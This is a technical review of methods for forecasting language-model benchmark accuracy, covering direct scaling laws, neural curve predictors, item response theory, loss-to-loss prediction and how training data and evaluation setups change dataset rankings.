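The benchmark was HumanEval, which has 164 short programming problems with automatic checks. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass those checks. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the developers describe the law they fitted:

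−(mean of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is the training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the mean is over problems. Hu and colleagues' pass-rate law has the same form, with the number of parameters in place of compute.

Averaging logarithms gives hard problems a large influence. Suppose a model passes one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average pass rate is 45.5%, but the average of the two logarithms corresponds to a rate of 9.5%. If the model never solves a third problem, the logarithm of its pass rate on that problem is minus infinity and the law cannot be used.

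The developers therefore dropped the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how smaller models performed. They published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. On some individual problems, performance got worse as models grew.

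Because OpenAI recorded the forecast in advance, nobody could have adjusted the formula to fit GPT-4's result. But the forecast gives no information about problems that small models cannot solve. Converting it into an ordinary HumanEval score also requires knowing how the pass rates are spread over the problems.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar law on Pythia checkpoints, using 128 math word problems from GSM8K. They took the logarithm of the average pass rate and added a constant for the error that would remain with unlimited compute. They tried to predict the performance of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model.

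With one attempt per problem, the forecast was reliable only if the fit included checkpoints trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The error was then about 10% of the negative logarithm of the share of problems solved. For a model that solves 3% of the problems, an error of that size would give a forecast of roughly 2.1% or 4.3%.

The added constant did not reliably indicate the best possible score. In the fit based on compute it was about 2, which would cap the pass rate at e^(−2), or about 14%, at any amount of compute. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced compute with parameters and tokens, the constant rose to 3.87, which implies a cap of 2%. The two fits used the same scores but gave very different caps, so neither cap is believable.

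They also related the pass rate to the probability that a model gives to the reference solutions. The constants hardly changed even when the relationship was fitted only to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target model, but the predictions were no more accurate overall. The formula also requires the target model's probabilities as input, so a forecaster would have to predict those first, as in a two-step forecast.

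### Apple's law for accuracy and compute

Krajewski and colleagues tested direct forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They trained 130 models at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of text, and scored them on twelve benchmarks. The training text was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics.

For multiple-choice tasks, they first rescaled accuracy to correct for chance, which they estimated from the average score of ten very small models. The rescaled accuracy Q then follows

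−log Q = A/C^α

where A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. This version applies to models with the same number of training tokens per parameter, here 20.

Suppose α = 0.2 and a model has Q = 0.50, so −ln Q is 0.69. Using ten times the compute multiplies −ln Q by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, which lowers it to 0.44 and raises Q to about 0.65. The table extends the example to both less and more compute and converts Q into accuracy on a four-option test.

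| Compute relative to the example model | Q | Accuracy with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.06 | 29.7% |
| 1/100 | 0.18 | 38.1% |
| 1/10 | 0.33 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 73.4% |
| 100 | 0.76 | 81.9% |

The gains first grow and then shrink, so the law produces an S-shape with only two constants. A power law for accuracy itself could not do this, because its curve only flattens as compute grows. But having only two constants limits the shape of the S-curve. On a logarithmic compute axis, it is always steepest at Q = 1/e, or 37% of the way from chance to a perfect score, whereas the S-curve used in two-step forecasts can be steepest at any accuracy.

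Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They compared the law with a more flexible six-constant curve that can change slope partway. The errors are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Two-constant law | Six-constant curve |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.6 |
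| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LBPP (harder coding problems) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Before rounding, each formula is more accurate on six benchmarks. The simpler formula has the lower average error mainly because it doesn't make errors as large as the other's worst ones. An average error of 2.0 points is small compared with the change in accuracy being predicted. In the example above, 6.7 times the compute would raise accuracy from 62.5% to about 72%.

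Some small errors are large relative to the score. On LBPP, the models solved only about one problem in nine, so an error of 1.5 points is about 13% of their score.

The researchers also fitted a version with separate terms for parameters and tokens:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The approach was tested on the runs with the most compute and on those with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study. The average error was 1.8 points, so the approach also works for models trained on far more text than is compute-optimal.

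### Why the two-step forecasts did worse

Krajewski and colleagues used the same models to test two-step forecasts, which first predict the loss on correct answers and then convert it to accuracy. The average error was 4.4 points when the second step used a straight line and 4.7 when it used an S-curve, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. They attribute the difference to "compounding of errors", since the second step can enlarge any error in the predicted loss.

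The average here is 1.5 points rather than 2.0, which suggests that this comparison covers fewer tasks. The 1.5 matches the direct law's average over ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag, and the six-constant curve's published average also matches its average over those five. The comparison is therefore probably limited to these multiple-choice tasks and does not show which method is better for written answers.

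Compounding errors are a plausible explanation, but Krajewski and colleagues did not isolate their effect. They could have done so by putting the large models' true losses into the second step and measuring the remaining error. They write that the two-step method often fits the small models better but extrapolates worse. On average, however, both two-step versions also fitted the small models less closely than the direct law did, so the shape of the curve from loss to accuracy may be part of the problem.

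When fitting the direct law, the researchers left out all runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. The first row of the example table would just miss this cutoff. A developer whose small models all score at chance therefore cannot fit the direct law, but can still use those models' task losses for the first step of a two-step forecast.

The twelve benchmarks do not include MMLU, on which small models often score at chance when they answer by letter. An appendix examines which MMLU subjects best predict the overall score, so the team did have MMLU results.

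The extrapolation is also short, because a developer who follows the same procedure has to train a model with at least 15% of the target's compute before making the forecast. The OLMo 2 ladder extrapolated to 80 to 190 times the compute of its largest run, so its larger errors do not prove that the two-step method is worse.

Finally, each fit applies to one training recipe. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, the same formula fitted eight general tasks well, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. They warn that the constants may also depend on the training settings.

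### A neural network that continues the accuracy curve

All of these formulas fix the shape of the curve in advance. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, researchers at New York University instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict the rest of a curve from its early part. It receives a model's past accuracies on a task, the amount of compute between them, and the probability that the latest checkpoint gives to each of 256,000 tokens of web text. The token probabilities preserve differences between tokens that an average loss hides.

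NeuNeu's training data came from 144 of the public *DataDecide* runs, one for each combination of six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and 24 datasets. With 66 tasks per run, this gave 9,504 accuracy curves. The researchers then tested NeuNeu on runs with a new random seed, runs on a dataset left out of its training data, Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. In each test, NeuNeu predicted the rest of a run's accuracies from those in the first 20%.

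Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves that convert average loss into accuracy. The table gives the errors, in points, for some of the tasks. The middle column is for a version of the network that is given past accuracies but no token probabilities.

| Task | S-curve from average loss | Past accuracies only | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
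| CommonsenseQA | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The headline average mostly reflects MMLU, because its 57 subjects appear to count as separate tasks. But NeuNeu is also more accurate on the other nine tasks, with an average error of 1.8 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-curves.

The researchers gave the S-curves the true loss at each later checkpoint, so all of the S-curves' error came from converting loss into accuracy and none from predicting the loss. In another respect, the comparison favored NeuNeu, because it saw the start of the run it was predicting. Each S-curve had to fit models trained on 24 datasets at once and could not adjust to the start of the run.

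About 90% of the improvement came from the accuracy history and the network's flexibility, and the other 10% came from individual token probabilities. When the researchers gave the network the average token probability instead, it did slightly worse than with no token information. The average seems to add little to a forecast that already uses the accuracy history, though the individual probabilities add something.

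NeuNeu also estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts. Its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual accuracies, close to the target. It correctly predicted which of two training runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curves.

A forecaster can examine the ceiling and steepness of a fitted S-curve, but NeuNeu has no such equation. Its predictions come from 19.5 million parameters, without an explanation. It also needs data from the first fifth of the run it is forecasting, so a developer can use it to decide whether to stop a run early, but not whether to start one. The researchers have not tested it on tasks with free-form answers.

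### Comparing predictions with a written solution

NeuNeu's tokens come from general web text, most of which has little to do with any particular benchmark. Patel and colleagues instead use text about the task. They give a model a problem followed by an expert's solution and record its predictions over the last 1,000 tokens of that solution. The model does not have to write anything, so the method can measure a model that cannot yet solve the problem.

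They calculate ten measures at each token. Suppose the model gives the expert's next token a probability of 30% and some other token 35%. The cross-entropy is then 1.2 nats, and the expert's token is among the model's top five choices but is not its first. Other measures record how uncertain the model is or how confidently it predicts a wrong token.

Each measure can be averaged in eight ways, for example by giving rare tokens more weight, which makes 80 combinations. One of these, cross-entropy with equal weights, is close to cloze-form task loss but covers a worked solution instead of a short answer.

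Patel and colleagues forecast accuracy using checkpoints from the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted the model's scores on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much training. For each benchmark, they chose the one of the 80 measures whose trend could be extrapolated best within the early checkpoints. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss on web text and 5.5 for forecasts from compute.

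The errors varied widely by task. On HellaSwag, the forecast from the new measure missed by 0.3 points and the forecast from loss by 9.4. On ARC-Easy, the new measure missed by 4.9 points and loss by only 0.1. On OpenBookQA, the new measure missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact. Patel and colleagues call their method comparable on the tasks where another method does better, which is too generous for ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA. The new measure had the smallest error on five of the ten benchmarks, all for the final checkpoint of a single model.

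The test also seems to use the measure's actual value at the final checkpoint, which a real forecaster would not have. Patel and colleagues checked separately whether they could predict that value. On six reasoning benchmarks, they extrapolated to about four times the training used in the fit, with an average error of 3% of the measure's range. They did not combine the two steps over the full 18-fold gap.

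The method may be more useful for comparisons. On *DataDecide*, the best measure ranked more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly using models with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Ranking the datasets by benchmark accuracy required roughly 10,000 times more compute to match that result.

The researchers trained a formula to rank 18 finished reasoning models, using four benchmarks, and tested it on two others. Its average rank correlation with the real scores was 0.81. In each trial they fitted the formula to 60% of the models but tested it on all 18, so most of the models in the test had also been used for fitting, though their scores on the two test benchmarks had not.

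No single measure works best everywhere. When Patel and colleagues had to choose just one for unseen benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.54. A combination of three reached 0.78, but it is hard to explain simply why those three should predict reasoning ability. The researchers consider the measures useful predictors whether or not anyone can interpret them.

The "expert" solutions in these tests came from strong language models. Patel and colleagues did not remove solutions with wrong answers, so the method can tolerate some mistakes. But a model trained on text from similar language models might score higher because it can predict the solutions' style easily, even if it is no better at the problems. Repeating the tests with human-written solutions would be a useful check.

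### A separate difficulty for every question

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each question its own difficulty. Someone who answers a hard question correctly then provides more evidence of ability than someone who answers an easy one. Truong and colleagues use this idea to forecast benchmark results. In their model, the expected score on a question is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

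where θ is the language model's ability, z is the question's difficulty and d measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

θ = a × log C + b

The forecaster extrapolates θ to the planned compute, calculates p for every question and averages the results. Suppose a test has three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, and d = 1 for all of them. A model with an ability of 0 has expected scores of 73%, 50% and 12%, an average of 45%. If more compute raises its ability to 1, the scores rise to 88%, 73% and 27%, and the average to 63%.

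Truong and colleagues used 6,612 *DataDecide* checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. In their main version, p is the length-corrected probability of the correct answer. They estimated question difficulties from models trained on 5 of the 25 datasets. For models trained on the other 20, they estimated ability from 50 questions per benchmark. They chose each question based on the model's earlier results, as some computerized exams do.

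The method was used to predict which datasets would produce the best 1-billion-parameter models. On ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, it did about as well as the usual two-step fit based on answer probabilities, which used all the questions. It did better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning.

It failed on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to questions that are too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC-Challenge. If all questions are about equally hard, choosing among them adds little information about a model's ability.

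Of the three methods from 2026, this one is the easiest to interpret because a forecaster can see which questions a model should start to get right. But it relies on the strong assumption that, with a positive d, every question gets easier as ability rises. The method therefore cannot represent GPT-4's worsening results on individual problems or the U-shaped curves that Wu and Lo found. Its main version also predicts the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

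Question difficulties must be estimated from the results of models already evaluated on the benchmark, so the method cannot forecast results on a new one. Truong and colleagues add that difficulties estimated under one evaluation setup may not apply to another. A question's difficulty could well change between cloze form and letter form.

In one experiment, they estimated ability from ARC-Easy alone and used it to predict the curve on ARC-Challenge. This worked well, which suggests a way to forecast scores on a hard test from an easier one. However, the difficulties of the hard questions still had to be estimated from earlier models, and the two tests contain the same kind of science question.

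### What pretraining compute says about finished models

Most of these forecasts are for base models. Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, can greatly raise a benchmark score without changing the pretraining compute, so even a perfect forecast for the base model can be far too low for the finished model.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high scores can get after post-training. They collected results for about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and tested over 2,000 more themselves. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute. At any given level, about 2% of models should score above the curve. The table shows each curve's value at 10²⁴ operations.

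| Benchmark | What it tests | 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | difficult BIG-Bench tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 56.3% |
| MATH, level 5 | the hardest competition problems in MATH | 53.9% |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps about a long text | 53.5% |
| GPQA | very difficult science questions | 42.4% |

To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the MATH problems, too many new models scored above the curve.

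Zhang and colleagues estimate that, for models with 13 billion parameters, the 98th percentile score in mathematics rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. These figures hold the number of parameters fixed but not the number of training tokens, so longer pretraining may explain part of both increases.

A 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 13 trillion tokens uses 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND shortcut. The table's 53.9% for MATH is therefore probably too low for recent models.

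The effect of post-training also depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the curve, so a forecast for a base model is a reasonable guide to the post-trained model's score. On MATH and IFEval, base models score far below the curve, so a forecaster would also have to estimate the gain from post-training, which has not been stable for mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential after post-training more reliably than it predicts base-model accuracy. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, while the 98th percentile of post-trained models' scores rose much more steadily with compute. Part of this difference is statistical, because one badly trained model has less effect on a high percentile of many scores.

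Taking compute into account improves the estimate less than one would expect from the smooth curves. On later models, the share below the curve differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues limited this test to the range of compute that the earlier and later models had in common, so it does not measure how well the curves would predict a model larger than those used to fit them.

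## Models trained on different data: when equal loss does not mean equal accuracy

Researchers who forecast from small models normally assume that the large model will train on the same kind of text. Developers who are still choosing their training data cannot assume this. They may have dozens of models trained on one dataset and want to know what those results imply for models trained on another.

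### Predicting one loss from another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, which ranged from educational web pages to a collection consisting entirely of code. The models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters. One formula, a shifted power law, connected most pairs of losses:

L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the known loss and L₁ is the loss to predict. E₀ and E₁ are the lowest values the two losses could reach with unlimited parameters and training text, and K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1, the relationship is a straight line.

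The formula can relate the training losses of two models with the same size and amount of training text but different datasets. For these pairs, κ was always between 0.88 and 1.13, so the curves were nearly straight. The formula can also relate one model's training loss to its cloze-form task loss, where the curves often bend more. The next table uses the constants the researchers fitted for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages. All losses are in nats per token.

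| Training loss | Task loss on HellaSwag | Task loss on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 3.05 | 4.75 |
| 2.47 | 2.56 | 3.72 |
| 2.22 | 2.33 | 2.91 |

The second drop in training loss is half as large as the first. On HellaSwag, the task loss falls roughly in proportion, by 0.49 and then 0.23. On ARC-Easy, it falls by 1.03 and then 0.81, so a given drop in training loss lowers the task loss more as training loss falls. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that text like the ARC-Easy questions is rare in the training data, and that models fit it only when they are large or late in training.

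The ARC-Easy fit sets E₁, its lower limit on loss, at 0.07 nats. An ideal model would then give each token of the correct answer a probability of about 93%, which is hard to believe when the answer could be worded in several ways. When their fits fail, the researchers consider lower limits like this one the most likely cause.

To test how well the curves extrapolate, they trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on each dataset, using about 20 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit the curves. They then considered a developer who has already trained such a model on FineWeb-Edu but has trained only eight small models on a new dataset. The table shows the relative error in predicting the task loss of a large model trained on the new dataset, averaged over the five other datasets.

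| Task | From training loss on FineWeb-Edu | From task loss of the FineWeb-Edu models | From compute alone | Assuming no difference between datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and technology | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

Training loss was a better starting point than task loss on two of the four tasks, probably because task loss is noisier. The method's advantage over a plain extrapolation from compute is modest, given that the developer must already have trained a large model. The method helped much more with fitting a full scaling law for training loss. A law fitted to eight runs alone explained 45% to 98% of the variation in loss across all 88 models on the new dataset, while a law translated from another dataset using the same eight runs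 explained about 99%.

### Why task loss carries over between datasets

All these predictions are of task loss, not accuracy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tried to predict error rates from training loss using a power law. However, a power law keeps rising with loss, while the error rate on a multiple-choice test levels off at chance. The fits were systematically wrong on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. Adding a fourth constant to flatten the curve at chance improved the fits on HellaSwag and MMLU but may have introduced errors on OpenBookQA and SciQ.

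Their most useful result for accuracy, reported in an appendix, is that models from all six datasets fell roughly on one curve per benchmark when they plotted error rate against task loss. When they plotted it against training loss instead, each dataset had its own curve. This supports Meta's shortcut of fitting the Llama 3 S-curve partly to older models with different training data. A developer who changes datasets would have to refit the step from compute to task loss but might be able to keep the step from task loss to accuracy.

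The researchers go further and suggest that training data affects accuracy only through task loss, but their plots cannot establish this. They judged the agreement by eye, saw possible exceptions at high losses on SciQ and HellaSwag, and did not test how well a curve fitted to five of the training datasets predicts accuracy for the sixth.

### Which changes to a model matter

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) asked which parts of a training recipe change the relationship between the losses. Using over 6,000 checkpoints, they changed one part at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Much of their evidence comes from two architectures, Llama and Mamba. Llama is a transformer, which has direct access to all the earlier tokens in its context, while Mamba compresses them into a running summary.

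The table shows models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion training tokens. The Pile is a mixed collection of text, used here without its copyrighted parts. Losses are in nats per token, and the losses on the four benchmarks are measured on the correct answers in cloze form.

| Training text | Design | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
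| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.94 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.18 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.14 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 3.76 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 3.73 |

The models trained on The Pile have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu as those trained on C4. Yet the C4 models do better on HellaSwag and PIQA, and The Pile models do better on ARC-Easy and MMLU. Measuring the loss on other text can change which dataset appears ahead, as Lourie, Hu and Cho showed with web text and code. But any single number per model still ranks the two datasets in one order, which will be wrong for some of the tasks.

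Changing the design from Llama to Mamba usually had a much smaller effect. The two designs share a curve overall, but individual models can lie further from it than the paper's summary suggests. The two FineWeb-Edu models have the same validation loss, but their task losses on ARC-Easy differ by 0.46 nats, which is more than the difference between The Pile and C4. Some of this may be noise, since a Mamba model with 368 million parameters, trained on the same text, had an MMLU loss of 3.26, compared with 2.14 for the slightly larger one in the table.

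Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that model size, context length, learning rate and learning rate schedule had no visible effect on the curve. The tokenizer had only a small effect once they measured loss in bits per byte. Some public Llama-type models deviated from the curve. The researchers suspect this is because those models use the same weights to read and predict tokens, but they did not test this explanation.

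The result on schedules seems to conflict with ByteDance's finding that models with equal training loss scored differently on GSM8K under different schedules. But ByteDance measured accuracy on written solutions, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on short answers, and equal task loss does not guarantee equal accuracy. Their law described Mamba's task loss on ARC-Challenge well even though the model never scored above chance there.

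Lourie and colleagues rely on this work when they hold the training data fixed and compare model designs by loss. They expect research on the data itself to need other techniques.

### Thirty-one public models on one line

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* seems to contradict all this. It compares 31 public models from many developers, who used different datasets, tokenizers and designs. It measures the models' loss in bits per character and relates it to their scores on 12 benchmarks. In each of three areas (knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics), the correlation was about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect straight line.

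The researchers got this result by measuring loss on text matched to each area, using recent web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for coding and mathematics papers for mathematics. The correlation was significantly weaker when they compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. Even a smaller mismatch weakened it, with MMLU scores having a correlation of −0.89 with loss on web pages and −0.93 with loss on textbooks. Loss on matched text is partway between general validation loss and task loss, so it can reflect some of the differences that training data makes.

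Even a strong correlation over a wide range of models can also come with errors large enough to matter in practice. Across all three areas combined, scores typically deviated from the line by 3.1 points. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but developers often have to choose between datasets whose results differ by a point or two.

The training data probably explains some of the deviations. Alibaba's Qwen models scored above the line in mathematics, and their token probabilities suggested that they had trained on questions from GSM8K and MATH. The researchers left them out of the mathematics fit. This is reasonable for measuring general ability, but anyone using the line to forecast the Qwen scores would have underestimated them. The DeepSeek-Coder models scored consistently above the line on two coding tests, perhaps for a similar reason.

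The straight line may also be an approximation. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) tested open code models on several programming languages and kinds of task, measured their loss on GitHub code they had not seen, and found a logarithmic relationship between loss and scores. If scores depend on the logarithm of bits per character, a drop from 0.4 to 0.3 raises them more than a drop from 0.5 to 0.4, so a straight line fitted to weaker models would underestimate the scores of stronger ones.

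The line also doesn't help with models that still score at chance. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* covers only well-trained base models and warns that its conclusions may not hold before an ability has emerged. It also fitted the line to existing models, without a held-out test.

### Same loss, different representations

Models trained on the same data can also differ in ways that their loss doesn't show. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models to nearly that level. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to recover a hidden grammatical category.

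| Model | Pretraining loss, nats | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 3.204 | 49.2% |
| Trained to keep the loss low but make its representations less useful | 3.206 | 42.3% |
| Hypothetical model whose representations are the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 39.7% |

The hypothetical model has the best loss and the worst accuracy. In other experiments, larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and accuracy kept improving after the loss had stopped falling. Among models with equal loss, the more accurate ones tended to be in flatter regions of the loss landscape, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training drifts toward these regions once the loss has reached its minimum.

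This evidence is a better reason to doubt forecasts for fine-tuned models than forecasts of cloze scores for base models. Cloze scoring uses only a model's output probabilities, so two models that give every text the same probabilities must get the same cloze accuracy, whatever their internal representations. Liu and colleagues found differences after training a classifier on the representations or fine-tuning the model. Their models also filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and real language models are far from the lowest possible loss.

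### Ranking datasets and forecasting scores

A developer choosing between datasets needs to know only how they rank. Suppose three datasets would give a large model accuracies of 60%, 62% and 64%. Forecasts of 50%, 52% and 54% are all 10 points too low but rank the datasets correctly. Forecasts of 61.5%, 61% and 64% are never off by more than 1.5 points, but they rank the first dataset above the second.

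*DataDecide* tests how often small models correctly pick which of two datasets gives the better 1-billion-parameter model. It trained models on 25 datasets, which form 300 pairs, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with up to 100 billion tokens each. Patel and colleagues found that small models' benchmark scores got about 85% of pairs right only when the small models used more than a tenth of the larger model's compute. They credit *DataDecide* with showing that measures based on the probability of the correct answer can predict the final ranking from 0.01% of the compute.

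Rankings on MMLU and ARC took much less compute to predict than rankings on HellaSwag, and rankings on SocialIQA were difficult to predict at every size. A ranking is easy to predict when the datasets differ a lot, so MMLU rankings can be easier to predict than HellaSwag rankings even though MMLU accuracy is among the hardest scores to forecast and HellaSwag accuracy rises smoothly. Among the three Mamba models in the table above, the lowest and highest task losses are 2.9 nats apart on MMLU, 1.1 on ARC-Easy and only 0.3 on HellaSwag.

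*Signal and Noise* generalizes the distinction with results from 375 open models on 30 benchmarks. Signal is how widely a benchmark separates better models from worse ones, and noise is the random variation in its scores. Decisions based on small models were more reliable on benchmarks with a high signal-to-noise ratio. Score forecasts had smaller errors on benchmarks with low noise.

For example, suppose candidate datasets differ by 10 points on one benchmark, where scores vary randomly by 2 points, and by 1 point on another, where they vary by 0.5. The first benchmark is better for choosing a dataset because its ratio of difference to random variation is 5, compared with 2 for the second. The second could still be easier to forecast because its scores vary less.

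Averaging a model's results over several checkpoints reduced the noise, and dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark made the overall score more reliable. Both changes were inexpensive, but with the second, a forecaster is predicting a different score from the one other people report.

### Two evaluation setups that reverse a ranking

The choice of scoring method can determine which dataset ranks first, even when the models stay the same. Qian and colleagues, at the University of Oslo, evaluated 26 models on 80 tasks. The models all had the same design and 2 billion parameters, and each was trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. For the six Norwegian datasets, they give an example of two setups that both seem reasonable.

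| Choice | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer form | cloze | letter |
| Measure | accuracy | answer probability |
| Length correction | none | per character |
| Putting tasks on one scale | correct for chance | compare with the average score on each task |
| Averaging | within each category of task first | over all tasks equally |

The two setups ranked the six datasets in nearly opposite orders, with 12 of the 15 pairs reversed (Kendall's τ = −0.6). MADLAD-400, a collection of Norwegian web text, ranked first under setup A and last under setup B. Two datasets machine-translated from English moved from the bottom under setup A to the top under setup B.

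The setups differ in five ways, so the example does not identify the cause. One possible cause is that setup B partly ranks the datasets by how well they teach a model to answer with one of the four letters. Every label in setup B is a single character, so the correction for length has no effect, and the measure is the probability that the model gives to the correct letter. A model that does no better than chance at choosing among the letters averages 25% if it puts all its probability on them, but 12.5% if it puts half on other text.

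For small models, the study recommends combining cloze form with answer probability and a correction for length. Neither setup does this. Setup A uses accuracy, the weakest measure at this size, and setup B uses letter form, the weakest format. The example shows how much a careless choice of setup can distort results, but it is not evidence that the recommended setup is equally unstable.

That recommendation rests on indirect evidence, though. Qian and colleagues judged setups by how their scores behave during training, but a setup can do well on that test and still consistently rank the wrong dataset first. Unlike *DataDecide*, the study does not check whether the dataset that does best with small models also does best with larger ones.

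Letter form and accuracy did better in the study's three larger models than in the small ones, mainly because of two criteria. The first was how steadily scores rose during training. Accuracy won 9% of its comparisons on this criterion for the small models and 53% for the larger ones. The second was how consistently a setup ranked the models. Letter form won 33% of its comparisons here for the small models and 71% for the larger ones, though a ranking of only three models is weak evidence.

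Teams can therefore rank datasets using cloze form for small models and letter form for large ones, as long as they check that the two forms give similar rankings. Forecasting a letter-form score from cloze results also requires predicting when the model will learn to answer with the option letters.

### Text that shares a benchmark's vocabulary

A dataset can also look better because its words resemble the benchmark's. In the photosynthesis example, "carbon dioxide and water" had a log-likelihood of −12 after the question and −20 after "Answer:" alone. Suppose that a new dataset contains many pages about fire extinguishers, which makes the phrase more likely in any context and raises these values to −10 and −18. Task loss falls from 0.72 to 0.60 bits per byte. But the question still raises the log-likelihood by 8 nats, so the model has learned nothing more about plants. The PMI score, which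 is this difference, would not change.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how closely the vocabulary of a dataset matches that of a benchmark:

mismatch = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is its share in the training data. The measure doesn't depend on word order or require a language model. For models with 3.36 billion parameters trained on C4, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM (another collection of filtered web text), it correctly predicted how the three datasets ranked by accuracy on all eight benchmarks in the main comparison. FineWeb-Edu was the closest match to the school science questions, and C4 was the closest match to HellaSwag and PIQA, the two tasks on which the C4 models of Mayilvahanan and colleagues had the lowest task loss.

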